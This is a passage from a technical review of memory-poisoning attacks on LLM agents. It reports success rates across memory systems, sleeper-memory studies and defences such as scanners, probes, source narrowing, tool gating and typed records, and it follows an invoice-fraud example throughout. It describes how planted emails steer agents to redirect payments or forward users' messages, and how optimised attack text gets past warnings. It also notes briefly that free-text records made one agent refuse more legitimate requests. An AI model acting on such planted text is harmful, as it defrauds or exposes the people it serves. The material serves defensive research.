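Reach equals the retrieval rate times the reach given retrieval. This assumes that reach requires retrieval, which is reasonable here because an agent has no other reason to send $10 to the attacker's account. With A-MEM and planted text that the researchers had optimised, reach is 93.37% × 47.13% = 44.01%. With Graphiti and unoptimised text, it is 33.43% × 23.21% = 7.76%. The insertion rate is not a separate factor because the retrieval rate already counts later sessions from runs in which nothing was stored.

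The table gives the results for GPT-5.6-Luna on the single-domain trajectories. In each cell, the first figure is for unoptimised text and the second is for optimised text.

| Memory system | Insertion rate | Retrieval rate | Reach given retrieval | Later-task reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% → 97.85% | 89.84% → 93.37% | 23.39% → 47.13% | 21.02% → 44.01% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% → 100.00% | 33.43% → 30.61% | 23.21% → 30.41% | 7.76% → 9.31% |
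| Letta | 98.92% → 95.70% | 64.88% → 72.21% | 23.59% → 64.06% | 15.30% → 46.26% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% → 77.42% | 56.70% → 71.65% | 13.93% → 29.33% | 7.90% → 21.02% |
| Memora | 97.85% → 98.92% | 86.18% → 92.81% | 23.65% → 32.07% | 20.38% → 29.76% |

Reach depends on how often the memory system retrieves the poison and how often the agent then acts on it. With unoptimised text, A-MEM's reach was almost three times Graphiti's because A-MEM retrieved the poison far more often. Once the poison was retrieved, the agent was about equally likely to act on it under either system.

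A language model optimised the planted text by rewriting it over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and results from a separate simulated environment. This mainly raised reach given retrieval, which doubled under A-MEM and nearly tripled under Letta. A-MEM's retrieval rate hardly changed. Under Mem0, the rewritten text also got into memory more often. These per-session rates understate how often an attacker gets something, since one success in a long run may be enough. With A-MEM and optimised text, the attack succeeded at least once in 71% of runs.

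How often an agent acts on poisoned text depends on the model as well as the memory system. When Yang and colleagues gave the same optimised texts to GPT-5.4-mini with Graphiti, retrieval returned poison in 38% of later sessions, but the agent acted on it in only 0.28%. With GLM-5.3-Flash and Letta, retrieval returned poison in every later session, and the agent acted on it in 15%.

These figures compare complete products. Graphiti returned up to 10 short facts, for instance, while A-MEM returned up to five notes that could contain much of a session's text. The table therefore cannot show how much of Graphiti's low retrieval rate comes from its ranking and how much from returning so little text.

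### Persistence and propagation

Poison can come back in entries written during the poisoned session, which Yang and colleagues call persistence, or in entries the software wrote or revised later, which they call propagation. The benchmark leaves retrieved memories out of the record it saves after each session, so the software cannot copy an old entry directly into a new one. But the record includes the agent's actions, so a payment to the fraudster would still put the false number into a new entry.

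With A-MEM and optimised text, 37% of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved only original entries, 13% only later ones and 50% both. Deleting the original entry would therefore have left poison in the context of most of these sessions. Across the five systems, optimising the text raised the share of poisoned retrievals that included a later entry by 15 to 31 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned entries together can make an instruction look like an established requirement. That is plausible, but the extra entries could also be a result of successful attacks. Each time an attack succeeds, the agent's actions create another poisoned record, so more persuasive text will produce more copies even if those copies have no further influence on the agent.

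The vocabulary is not settled. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), a paper on ordinary errors in agent memory, calls it "propagation" when an old error affects what the agent does, and "reproduction" when that influence ends up in a new memory.

### Unrelated tasks and fuller memories

When a trajectory mixed all four domains, planted text had much less effect on tasks outside its target domain. With A-MEM, later-task reach was 22.34% within the target domain and 3.54% outside it. Outside the target domain, the planted text was usually still retrieved, but the agent seldom acted on it. The retrieval rate fell only from 82% to 66%, while reach given retrieval fell from 27% to 5%. With Graphiti, the agent never acted on the planted text outside the target domain.

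In the mixed trajectories, which lasted up to 60 sessions, the attacks' reach also declined as more sessions followed the poisoned one, under every system except Letta. Under Letta it stayed at around 15%, which Yang and colleagues connect with its always-loaded core blocks.

A memory that holds a lot of harmless text offers some protection. The researchers filled each memory with an average of 48 harmless sessions (about 500 messages) before repeating the mixed trajectories.

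| Memory system | Retrieval rate, empty → filled | Later-task reach, empty → filled |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99% → 37.98% | 8.24% → 4.66% |
| Graphiti | 13.17% → 5.32% | 2.73% → 1.54% |
| Letta | 55.66% → 7.94% | 14.29% → 0.00% |
| Mem0 | 38.02% → 19.38% | 6.43% → 2.58% |
| Memora | 74.42% → 44.18% | 8.44% → 5.32% |

For A-MEM and Memora, reach stayed at about 12% when the poison was retrieved, so almost all of the protection came from existing memories taking places in the context that the poison could have filled. Letta's reach fell from the highest to zero. The existing memories may have kept the poison out of its core blocks, though Yang and colleagues did not test this directly. With Memora, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs when the memory was already filled.

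*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a small study of health-record agents, found an even larger effect. It repeated the MINJA attack, in which an ordinary user's questions lead the agent to confuse two patients. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to about 6% and 0%.

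Retrieving more records undid part of this. The agent ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another.

| Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 38% | 27% |

When the agent retrieved only three records, correct records about the patient tended to outrank the poisoned ones, while retrieving ten left room for both. Increasing the number of attack questions from two to four made no significant difference.

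Sunil and colleagues infer that an attack would be very difficult in a hospital system with millions of records. This goes further than their evidence, which comes from one pair of patients and two small models. The PoisonedRAG attack worked against more than two million texts, so size alone offers little protection. The number of records that match a query well enough to compete with the poisoned one matters more than the total. A hospital may have millions of records but only a handful about a given patient, and the printing firm may have only one or two that mention its supplier's bank account.

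### The sleeper memory study

*Hidden in Memory* covers a longer chain, beginning with the document that carries the attack. It separates injection (the software stores the invented memory), retrieval (the memory enters the context of a later conversation) and use (the assistant's behaviour follows it). Retrieval and use are each measured only among the cases that got that far, so end-to-end success is the product of three rates:

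$$\text{success} = \text{injection} \times \text{retrieval} \times \text{use}$$

The researchers hid a reusable attack text in 700 documents, including legal filings, emails and program code. In 500 of them, the invented memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances. In the other 200, it was meant to change an agent's actions, for example by sending finished files to an outside address. Half of the later requests were closely related to the invented memory.

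Once a poisoned memory was in the context, agents acted on it in 60% to 89% of tests with related tasks, depending on the model, and in 6% to 17% of tests with unrelated tasks. The researchers measured this separately from injection so that models that rarely stored the attack would still have enough test cases.

Those percentages are easier to interpret alongside the end-to-end figures in the next table. In those tests, a language model selected which memories to retrieve. The first four columns of figures are for related agent tasks.

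| Model | Injected | Retrieved, if injected | Used, if retrieved | End to end, related task | End to end, unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66.0% | 3.0% |

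Claude Sonnet 4.6 was safer in this test because it rarely stored the attack. Its two rates of 100% are based on only three cases, and in the separate, larger test it still used 60% of the related memories placed in its context.

The low rates for unrelated tasks depend partly on how the software selects memories. When a model made the selection, it returned 13% to 18% of the planted memories for unrelated agent tasks. A similarity search that always returned the top five memories from a store of 40 to 60 returned 98% to 99% of the planted ones. The paper attributes the higher rates to similar wording in requests to agents and the planted memories, which describe ways of working.

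On this basis, it estimates that similarity search could raise end-to-end success on unrelated tasks to as much as 27.5%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is probably too high, because the estimate assumes that Gemini would use every retrieved memory as often as it used the dozen or so that the selecting model had judged relevant. When the researchers put all memories into the context, which also guarantees retrieval, Gemini's end-to-end success rate on unrelated tasks was 7%, and no model exceeded 11%.

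### Warnings, scanners and probes

The same study tested several defences, all of which act before the memory is stored. The simplest was a warning in the system prompt not to save memories based on outside content alone. In tests with invented preferences and personal details, it reduced injection to zero on Gemini 3.1 Pro but left it at 96.8% on GPT-5.4. A longer warning, refined with an automated optimiser, reduced injection to between 0% and 6.2% on all six models tested. When the researchers then optimised the attack against that warning, injection on Kimi K2.6 rose from 6.2% to 64.6%. Neither warning did much to stop the assistants from saving things when users asked them to.

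Another defence used a separate language model to scan each document for planted instructions. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the poisoned documents and none of the clean ones. It also found the planted passage in more than 95% of cases, so software could remove it and keep the rest of the document. The smallest model found the passage in fewer than half of cases.

All the attacks in this scanner test contained instructions, such as a fake request to update the user's profile. The screening system Karunanidhi tested had the same weakness as PromptArmor. It caught 83% of indirect prompt injections on one benchmark but none of the 360 false exchanges.

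The third defence uses probes, simple classifiers that the researchers trained to tell the model's internal activations on poisoned documents from those on clean ones. The best single-layer probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, although they were trained on only 125 documents and their poisoned versions. Probes trained on one model also worked moderately well on another, scoring 0.74 to 0.85, once the researchers had aligned the two models' activations.

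A company can use such a probe only if it has access to the model's internals. The training labels recorded whether a document contained the attack, not whether the attack had succeeded. A probe may therefore have learned to recognise this style of attack text, and a false statement without instructions might not produce the same signal.

### Why a model acts on what it remembers

*Hidden in Memory* uses the term "contextual assimilation" to explain how a planted memory steers the model. The model treats the memory as useful background and can follow it while still appearing to do what the user asked. A memory might pass as background because it looks like a preference, a precedent or a fact about the task.

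Both large studies found a gap between related and unrelated tasks. The gap fits this explanation but does not prove it, because a related task also gives the agent more opportunity to do what the attacker wants. An assistant drawing up a holiday rota, for example, has no payment to misdirect, even if it treats the false account number as correct.

The evidence that models defer to apparent preferences comes mostly from examples. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants give too much weight to what they remember about a user. In one example, an assistant recommended a product called Atlas while acknowledging that its rival, Boreal, had better numbers. The paper attributes many such failures to the decision after retrieval, when the model treats an old preference as the goal of the current task. In the sleeper study, assistants used invented brand preferences in 41.5% of conversations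 and invented political or other beliefs in 28.0%, but the two sets of memories also differed in subject, so the gap may not be due to the difference between preferences and beliefs.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test because it kept the claim the same and changed only its framing. The agent HERMES saved the claim as a note in 74% of runs when it was framed as a signed memory, but in only 23% when it was framed as a personal opinion. Framing seems to matter much less for later behaviour than for whether a claim is saved. Claims framed as opinions led to failures in 40% to 41% of later tasks, compared with 44% to 48% for claims framed as facts about the agent's environment.

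Researchers have studied precedent more directly, though with ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin et al., 2025) found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. Similar tasks often have similar answers, so this correlation alone is weak evidence that the old output influenced the new one.

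Their comparison of storage rules is stronger evidence, because the agents started with the same memory and differed only in what they added to it. A health-record agent that stored every result, including wrong ones, reached 13% accuracy. It reached 17% when it stored nothing new and 39% when it stored only results that matched the known correct answer. A driving agent showed the same pattern, but a network-security agent showed little difference. Correct examples may also explain why Llama resisted the health-record attack. Sunil and colleagues report that the poison got through in almost every attempt, yet the model followed the correct examples beside it.

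Karunanidhi's experiment tests the remaining possibility, that models accept a memory as a fact. Plain false statements alone destroyed most of the memory's value, although only part of the loss came from the model repeating the false answer. The model had instructions to answer only from its memories, so the experiment does not show whether it would believe a memory over a reliable document in the same context. The printing firm's assistant would face that choice if the invoice record still showed the old account number. If the stored entry is its only source for the number, the assistant has nothing to compare the entry with.

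## Why text the model does not read cannot steer it

The false account number can redirect a payment only if it, or something that depends on it, gets into the model's context. The rule of least exposure therefore lets the model read only what the current task needs. The rule works even if nobody recognises the poisoned text, which matters because the scanners in the MPBench and GhostWriter tests missed more than half of the attacks that looked like ordinary facts.

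### The argument

A model's output depends on its context, its weights and the random choices it makes as it generates text. Pick one source, such as an email, and hold everything else fixed. Let $C(s)$ be the context that the software assembles when the source contains the text $s$, and let $P(a \mid C)$ be the probability that the model proposes action $a$ after reading context $C$. For any two texts $s$ and $s'$ that an attacker might put in the source:

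$$C(s) = C(s') \;\Rightarrow\; P(a \mid C(s)) = P(a \mid C(s')) \quad \text{for every } a$$

If both texts lead to the same context, the model is equally likely to make any given proposal with either text. This does not depend on the model's judgement, so it holds even for a model that obeys every instruction it reads.

An agent calls the model many times during a task, and the condition has to hold for every call. If the first context does not depend on the email, neither does the first proposal. If the tool that runs next also returns the same result whatever the email contains, the second context does not depend on the email either, and so on to the end of the task. This is a version of noninterference, an older idea in computer security. *AgentSecBench* (2026) describes noninterference as the question of whether changes in a protected input can affect an observable output.

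Let $R$ be the agent's exposure, meaning all the sources whose content can reach the context during the task, directly or through something derived from them. Let $W$ be the sources that an attacker can write to or influence. The poisonable inputs are the overlap:

$$\text{poisonable inputs} = R \cap W$$

The aim of least exposure is to shrink $R$. In the product rule from Yang and colleagues, this corresponds to lowering the retrieval rate. If that rate is zero, the attacker's reach is also zero, however readily the model would have acted on the poison.

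Gao and colleagues came close to testing this argument directly by removing the planted entries from memory. Across their three types of attack, removal turned between 89% and 96% of the poisoned answers back into clean ones. The same models gave the clean answer 94.4% of the time with unpoisoned memory, so ordinary errors could explain much of the rest.

### When leaving a source out is not enough

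Suppose the printing firm's software blocks the March email from the context but keeps a summary of that week's correspondence. If the summary includes the new account number, the email is still in $R$. Deleting the email would also leave the number in the summary. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that contamination can survive in summaries, search indexes and copies after someone deletes the visible entry.

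In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) inserted 71 invented secrets, such as door codes, into long conversations and had a 7-billion-parameter model write memories from them. For 60 of the secrets, the exact text ended up in at least one memory. When they made only the original messages unreadable, someone with access to the storage could still recover information about 67 of the secrets.

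Their remedy is to record everything in the model's context as a parent of whatever memory the model writes. Forgetting a message then makes all its descendants unreadable, and none of the 71 secrets remained recoverable. Ameur and colleagues prove that, if the sources are independent, a memory that does not descend from a message does not depend on it. But the software has to record descent when each memory is written. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that systems that merge memories into lossy summaries destroy the record a later clean-up would need.

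This rule also catches many harmless memories. If a share $p$ of the messages is bad and a memory draws on $f$ messages, the probability that none of them is bad is about:

$$(1-p)^f$$

When the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, each memory drew on an average of 181.5 messages, and forgetting 1% of messages removed 73.0% of the derived memories. When it wrote from windows of four messages, the loss was 3.8%. The experiment concerned secrets, but the same calculation gives the share of memories that a model writes with poisoned text in its context. Not all of those memories would be false, but software that tracks only which messages each memory came from could not identify the false ones. Least exposure therefore matters when an agent writes memories as well as when it acts on them.

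A source can also change the model's context without any of its text entering it. Suppose the software retrieves the three entries most similar to a request and then discards any that came from outside the firm. A fraudster sends three emails about paying a supplier, and they take all three places. The software discards them, but they have pushed the firm's own record of the supplier's account into fourth place, so the model never receives it. Filtering before ranking prevents this, provided the ranking uses only the permitted entries. The proof by Ameur and colleagues takes the retrieved entries as given, so it does not cover this case.

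Poisoned text can also influence later sessions through the agent's actions. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) notes that untrusted text spreads through an agent's intermediate decisions as well as through copied content. If the March email had led the assistant to edit the supplier's entry in the accounts software, a later session would read the false number from a source that looks internal.

Finally, software can put a value into an action without showing it to the model. The model might propose paying "the account in the stored record" and leave the software to fill in the number. If that number came from the fraudster's email, the money still goes to the fraudster, even though the email had no effect on the model's choice. *SPIDES* (2026), a design for agents that use web browsers, accounts for this by treating a transfer as free of untrusted influence only if neither the context nor the tool's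 inputs, including values the model never saw, contain untrusted information.

### Counting the inputs to a supplier payment

The following table is an illustrative example with invented sources, in which only the bookkeeper can edit the printing firm's supplier register. Before narrowing, the owner asks for the payment at the end of a long session. After narrowing, the agent makes the payment in a fresh context with four permitted sources.

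| Source | Can an outsider write to it or influence it? | Read before narrowing | Read after narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's request | No | Yes | Yes |
| System instructions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier register | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier's latest invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stored note with the new account number | Yes | Yes | No |
| Digest of the week's correspondence | Yes | Yes | No |
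| This morning's inbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web page about paper prices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of poisonable inputs | | 5 | 1 |

The benefit of going from five poisonable inputs to one depends on how much harder it is to forge an invoice than to send an email. One poisoned input can be enough for fraud, and a determined attacker will concentrate on whichever one is left, so fraud does not become five times less likely.

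A real inventory would also be longer, because agents load some text automatically. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) describes agents that load files for all of a user's projects, for one project or for a single session, and some that load new skills while they run.

The assistant must read at least part of the invoice to pay it. A fraudster who has broken into the supplier's mailbox could send a convincing invoice with a different account number. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that an agent's decision should depend only on the task-relevant content of untrusted data. But the account number on an invoice is task-relevant, so an agent that met this standard could still pay the fraudster.

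Irrelevant remarks in a document the model needs can also affect its decisions. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) tested whether text without instructions shifts a model's decisions when it arrives as a tool result. Four of the five models became more cautious after negative text and less cautious after positive text. The fifth, Mistral, became less cautious after negative text.

The firm can also limit which parts of the invoice the model reads. If software passes the model only the invoice number, amount and due date, and takes the account from the register, a forged invoice can no longer redirect the payment, though it can still inflate the amount.

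### Least privilege and need-to-know

The idea behind least exposure is much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included least privilege among eight design principles for secure systems. Under this principle, every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the military's need-to-know rule as an example.

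Need-to-know rules mainly prevent leaks, since a clerk who has never seen a file cannot leak it. Least exposure uses the same restriction to protect the reader from poisoned text. An assistant that does not open the mailbox while making a payment cannot leak its contents or take a false account number from it.

Some writers call the rule context minimisation, while *Least Privilege for Context Windows*, a blog post by the software vendor hoop.dev, presents it as least privilege applied to the context window. Programmers already use "least exposure" for a different rule, which Simpson explains in *Deep JavaScript Foundations, v3* as keeping everything in a program private by default and exposing only the minimum necessary. Nobody appears to have coined the phrase specifically for AI agents.

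*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox, an agent design based on Saltzer and Schroeder's security principles. A persistent agent keeps the user's long-term profile. For each task, a "data minimizer" passes only the necessary parts of that profile to a temporary agent, which deals with outside services and shuts down when the task ends. A firewall checks the temporary agent's messages, and another filter checks its answer before the persistent agent receives it.

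They tested the design with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with attacks planted in tool results. Averaged over the benchmark's four task areas, the attack success rate fell from 44.4% to 4.3%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell only slightly, from 83.8% to 82.0%. These figures are for the whole design, so they do not show how much the data minimizer contributed. The minimizer mainly keeps private data away from the temporary agent, which still reads what outside services send after the firewall has processed it.

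### Hiding tools instead of text

Another approach leaves the text alone and limits which tools the model can see. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose a version called risk-aware causal gating. A developer describes each tool in advance: what it needs, what it produces, how risky it is and which approvals it requires. At each step, software looks for the sequence of tools that reaches the goal with the lowest score:

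$$\text{score} = \text{number of steps} + \lambda \times \text{total risk}$$

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The setting $\lambda$ controls how strongly the software avoids risk. The model sees only the tools for the next step, and riskier ones stay hidden until the required approvals are on record. For example, an agent that is summarising an email has no tool for sending one, so an instruction in the email to forward it cannot succeed.

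Iyer and Babu tested this on their own benchmark with a simple program that followed a planted instruction whenever the target tool was visible. The attacks succeeded every time when all 100 tools were visible, 25% of the time when software selected tools by usefulness alone, and never with gating. The program still completed every task with $\lambda$ set to 2, but at 0.5, gating blocked half of the tasks that needed an approved action. In tests with seven language models, gating also cut the attack success rate from 25% to zero.

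Gating cut the attack success rate to zero because an agent cannot call a tool that the software withholds. The 25% rate without gating comes from the benchmark's design, in which 20 of the 80 attacked tasks offered a risky shortcut. A more informative test let the attacker forge approvals, and the success rate with gating went back up to 25%. The benchmark also defines approval generously. It lets the tool that reads an email establish approval to delete it, assuming that the approval comes from verified metadata or the user and not from the email's text.

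Gating would not have protected the printing firm, because paying an invoice requires the payment tool. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method does not stop an agent from giving an authorised tool the wrong arguments, such as a fraudster's account number. A designer can combine gating with least exposure, which can keep the false number out of what the model reads. But under least exposure alone, poisoned text that gets in through a needed document can steer the agent to use any of its tools.

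### Harmless history as material for an attack

The owner's past conversations with the assistant are not poisonable inputs if no outsider can write to them, but they can still help an attacker who can read them. In *ContextLure*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who reads an ordinary conversation between a user and an agent and later plants a single message in a tool result. The message cites something true from the conversation to justify an unauthorised action. At the printing firm, a fraudster who knew that last month's transfer had failed could present a new account number as the solution.

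On AgentDojo, this raised the attack success rate against one model from 20.3% with the benchmark's own attack to 33.8%. (The abstract gives a top figure of 67.4%, but in the main results table that number is the share of ordinary tasks completed during attacks.) On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the rate rose from 40.8% to 87.3%.

Much of the gain came from more persuasive wording. In a separate comparison, the ordinary attack succeeded in 24.6% of attempts. Rewriting it without details from the conversation history raised the success rate to 38.0%, and including those details raised it by another 6.6 percentage points, to 44.6%.

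Removing old conversations from the context should weaken the attack, because the agent would have nothing to match the attacker's details against. However, Han and colleagues did not test this, and an agent might believe a plausible reference to a conversation it cannot see.

Removing trusted text can also make an agent more vulnerable to poisoning. In the health-record tests by Sunil and colleagues, correct records about a patient helped the agent resist poisoned ones. For a payment, the firm should drop the old chat history but keep the supplier register, so the model has a correct number to compare with a false one.

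### Choosing what the model may read

All of this assumes that someone can tell what a task needs before it starts. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why this is difficult for agents. An ordinary phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent's needs become clear only when the user states the task, and the statement is often incomplete. To comment on an issue on GitLab, an agent needs access only to that issue and its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different access, and its context may already contain untrusted text.

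One defense is to choose the sources from the user's request before the model reads anything untrusted, so that an attacker's text cannot affect the choice. A poisoned document may still influence which of the permitted sources the model reads first, but it cannot add a source to the set. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of agents, the planner likewise decides which untrusted data to accept before it sees any of that data. A planner can still accept too much, and two attacks in the paper succeeded for this reason.

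Choosing early also makes the agent less flexible. If the invoice refers to a credit note that is not on the list, the assistant has to stop. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest software could clear the context and choose again, which is secure but loses what the agent has learned. The software could also ask the owner, who would have to judge whether the task really needs the credit note or whether it is part of the fraud.

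Least exposure is harder to apply to open-ended tasks. An assistant looking for a cheaper paper supplier has to read web pages that nobody can list in advance, all written by outsiders. Least exposure can do little to reduce the number of poisonable inputs here, but it can keep the search separate from the mailbox and the bank, so that the session that reads the web pages doesn't make the payments. If the payment session receives a summary of the search, though, it is exposed to the web pages too. A separate model that returns only fixed fields, such as a name and a price, would leave less room for an attack.

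Reading more does not always improve an agent's work, either. In tests by Ameur and colleagues, a small model answering 60 questions about long conversations scored 24.1 out of 100 with memories written from four-message windows and 12.9 with memories written from whole sessions. That result is about how an agent writes memories, though, and is little evidence of how widely it should search for a supplier.

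Whoever selects the sources can also make a mistake or be tricked. If a language model selects them by reading the stored entries, as in some of the *Hidden in Memory* tests, poisoned entries can influence its choice. Showing the model only titles reduces the risk but does not remove it, since outsiders also write email subject lines and file names. The safest selector sees only the user's request and a list of sources whose names the firm controls. Even then, the attacker may have influenced the request. An owner who has seen the March email might tell the assistant to pay the supplier using the new bank details, and the task would then need that email as a source.

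## Limiting what long-term memory returns

Long-term memory is hard to narrow by listing permitted sources, because one store can mix the owner's instructions with text from every email and web page the agent has read. Permitting "memory" as a source for a payment would let all of that text influence the payment. Designers can divide the store, restrict what enters it, or restrict what it returns for a particular request, but each method also removes something the agent could have used.

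### Separate stores

AWS's *Design principles* for AI agents recommends separate memory for each session, user, organisation and agent. This separation is often only logical. Mem0, for example, keeps everyone's memories in the same physical storage and filters each search by user, agent, session and application, according to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026). The agents examined in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) did not separate memory at all, so every task could read every note.

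A separate store for each user keeps out entries that other users wrote. It would not help the printing firm's owner, because the false account number arrived in the owner's own email. A separate store for payments would help, because the assistant saved the number while reading mail, so the entry would be in a different store. However, when making payments, the assistant would also lose access to useful facts from the mail, such as a supplier's promise of a discount.

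*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate memory store for each user on a health-record agent whose users had previously shared one memory. The separate stores stopped every MINJA attack, but they also removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved.

An agent can sometimes complete a task without a memory it would otherwise have used. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that used only their own user's experience with agents that also borrowed general procedures from other users. Without borrowing, the share of correct steps on a web-navigation benchmark was 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points lower, depending on the model. Sharing users' personal preferences as well as procedures gave lower average scores than sharing procedures alone. An organisation could therefore share procedures and keep each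 user's preferences separate, although a hostile user could still poison a shared procedure.

### Typed records

A typed record has fixed fields, such as supplier, account number and source, instead of free text. This keeps out text that fits no field, such as an instruction to forward the month-end report, but a false account number can still get in because it fits the account field. The agent also loses details that have no field, such as why the owner once skipped the usual phone call.

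Typed records can also make ordinary errors worse. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tested this without an attacker. One model read an organisation's messages and recorded who had permission to do what. A second model then used only those records to decide whether to carry out purchases, trades and security changes. When the first model updated the records one session at a time, the second carried out 27.7% of unauthorised requests with typed records and 14.9% with free text. When the first model read the whole history at once, the rates were 0.8% with typed records and 1.3% with free text.

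In procurement and finance, the usual mistake was to treat someone's mention of an old permission as a new grant. Free text had a drawback too, because it led the agent to refuse more legitimate requests. Rebuilding the typed records from the full history every three sessions cut unauthorised actions to 4.3% without reducing legitimate ones on average, but it required up to three times as much input. The main security benefit of typed records is that ordinary software can check their fields.

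### Expiry

A 30-day limit on stored facts would have removed the false account number before the owner paid the supplier six weeks later. It would also have removed correct facts that nobody renewed, and a fraudster could get around it by sending the email a week before an invoice was due. Expiry suits temporary notes better. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, propose letting an agent write task notes under a lease that expires automatically after a set period.

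An expiry date has no effect unless retrieval enforces it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five memory systems with a revoked company policy and its replacement. No system enforced the revocation in every case. Two returned both policies and ranked the revoked one higher in every scenario, and agents using those two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The model received the text of the policies but not the field that marked one as revoked.

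Some systems forget entries that seem unimportant, but an attacker can make a planted entry look important. *MemPoison: Bypassing Selective Memory Mechanisms to Plant Backdoors in LLM Agents* (2026), a different paper from the *MemPoison* discussed earlier, found that its attack stayed effective when the memory system forgot, merged or updated entries.

### Fewer retrieved items

Returning fewer items leaves every source in memory, but it makes a poisoned entry less likely to reach the agent when correct entries rank higher. This helped in the health-record tests by Sunil and colleagues. If the false entry ranks first, as in Karunanidhi's tests, the agent receives it even when the software returns only one item. With fewer items, the agent may also miss something relevant. In a coding test by Hu and colleagues, a model given all of a user's stored preferences scored 3.21 points higher on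 a 100-point scale than one using their selective method.

A second model can also filter the results of a search. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how much one such filter, called a reranker, and three other defences harmed ordinary conversations with no attack. The reranker used a model to judge whether to trust each of the ten memories retrieved for a question. It dropped only 2.2% of the memories, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A blind audit of 50 dropped memories found a reason in the content for dropping only 2. The model was given neither the question nor the conversation behind each memory, which may explain its poor judgement.

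Even so, the reranker did not measurably reduce accuracy. The estimated change was +0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +3.8. The extra token use was small for all four defences:

| Defence | Extra tokens | What it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Search for suspicious phrases | 0% | Nothing |
| Check on where text came from | 0% | Nothing |
| Model looks for anomalies before storage | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
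| Model filters retrieved memories | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories |
| All four together | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of memories |

No defence detectably reduced accuracy, but Bhowmik could not rule out losses of one or two points. The result for the origin check is uninformative because the conversations did not record where text came from, so the check treated everything as the user's words and had nothing to block. An earlier version of the study reported a 4.4-point accuracy loss for the reranker, but about two-thirds of that loss came from using a different model to answer the questions.

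### Review before promotion

Zha and Wang divide memory into a candidate store and a trusted store. The agent can write anything to the first, but only the second loads automatically. Software promotes a candidate $c$ only if it passes every check:

$$\text{Promote}(c)=1 \iff \text{Schema}(c)\land\text{SourceAllowed}(c)\land\text{ScopeAllowed}(c)\land\text{Auth}(c)\le A_{\max}\land\text{TTL}(c)\le T_{\max}$$

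The model can propose a memory entry but cannot approve it. The entry must fit an approved format, come from an allowed source, apply only where permitted, stay below a maximum level of authority, and expire soon enough.

This stops the agent from loading unreviewed entries. The false account number might still pass if the firm allows supplier emails as a source, because it looks like an ordinary contact detail. A reviewer could phone the supplier to check, but the assistant could not use a genuine change until someone did. Zha and Wang report that their full defence, which includes other controls, blocked all their demonstrated attacks without disrupting normal work. They give no figures for usefulness, but they acknowledge that typed promotion limits what agents can remember.

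### What narrowing costs an email assistant

*Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured security and usefulness. In the attack, an outsider sends one email with hidden instructions, which the assistant stores in long-term memory while reading the inbox. The instructions stay dormant until the user discusses a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker. The attacker knows the system prompt, the tools and the type of memory, but cannot write to the memory directly.

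A language model adapted the malicious email to each combination of subject, memory type and defence by repeatedly rewriting it, using scores and comments on earlier attempts. The researchers then tested the best version on new conversations, with 100 harmless sessions between the malicious email and the sensitive one.

The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first figure in each cell is the attack success rate and the second is average success across seven kinds of ordinary task. Each of the five subjects had only four test conversations, so small differences in attack success mean little.

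| Defence | List of saved facts | Mem0 | Search over old conversations | Recent history in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 74% | 80% / 94% | 85% / 99% | 100% / 86% |
| Store only the user's messages | not applicable | 10% / 76% | 5% / 89% | 5% / 75% |
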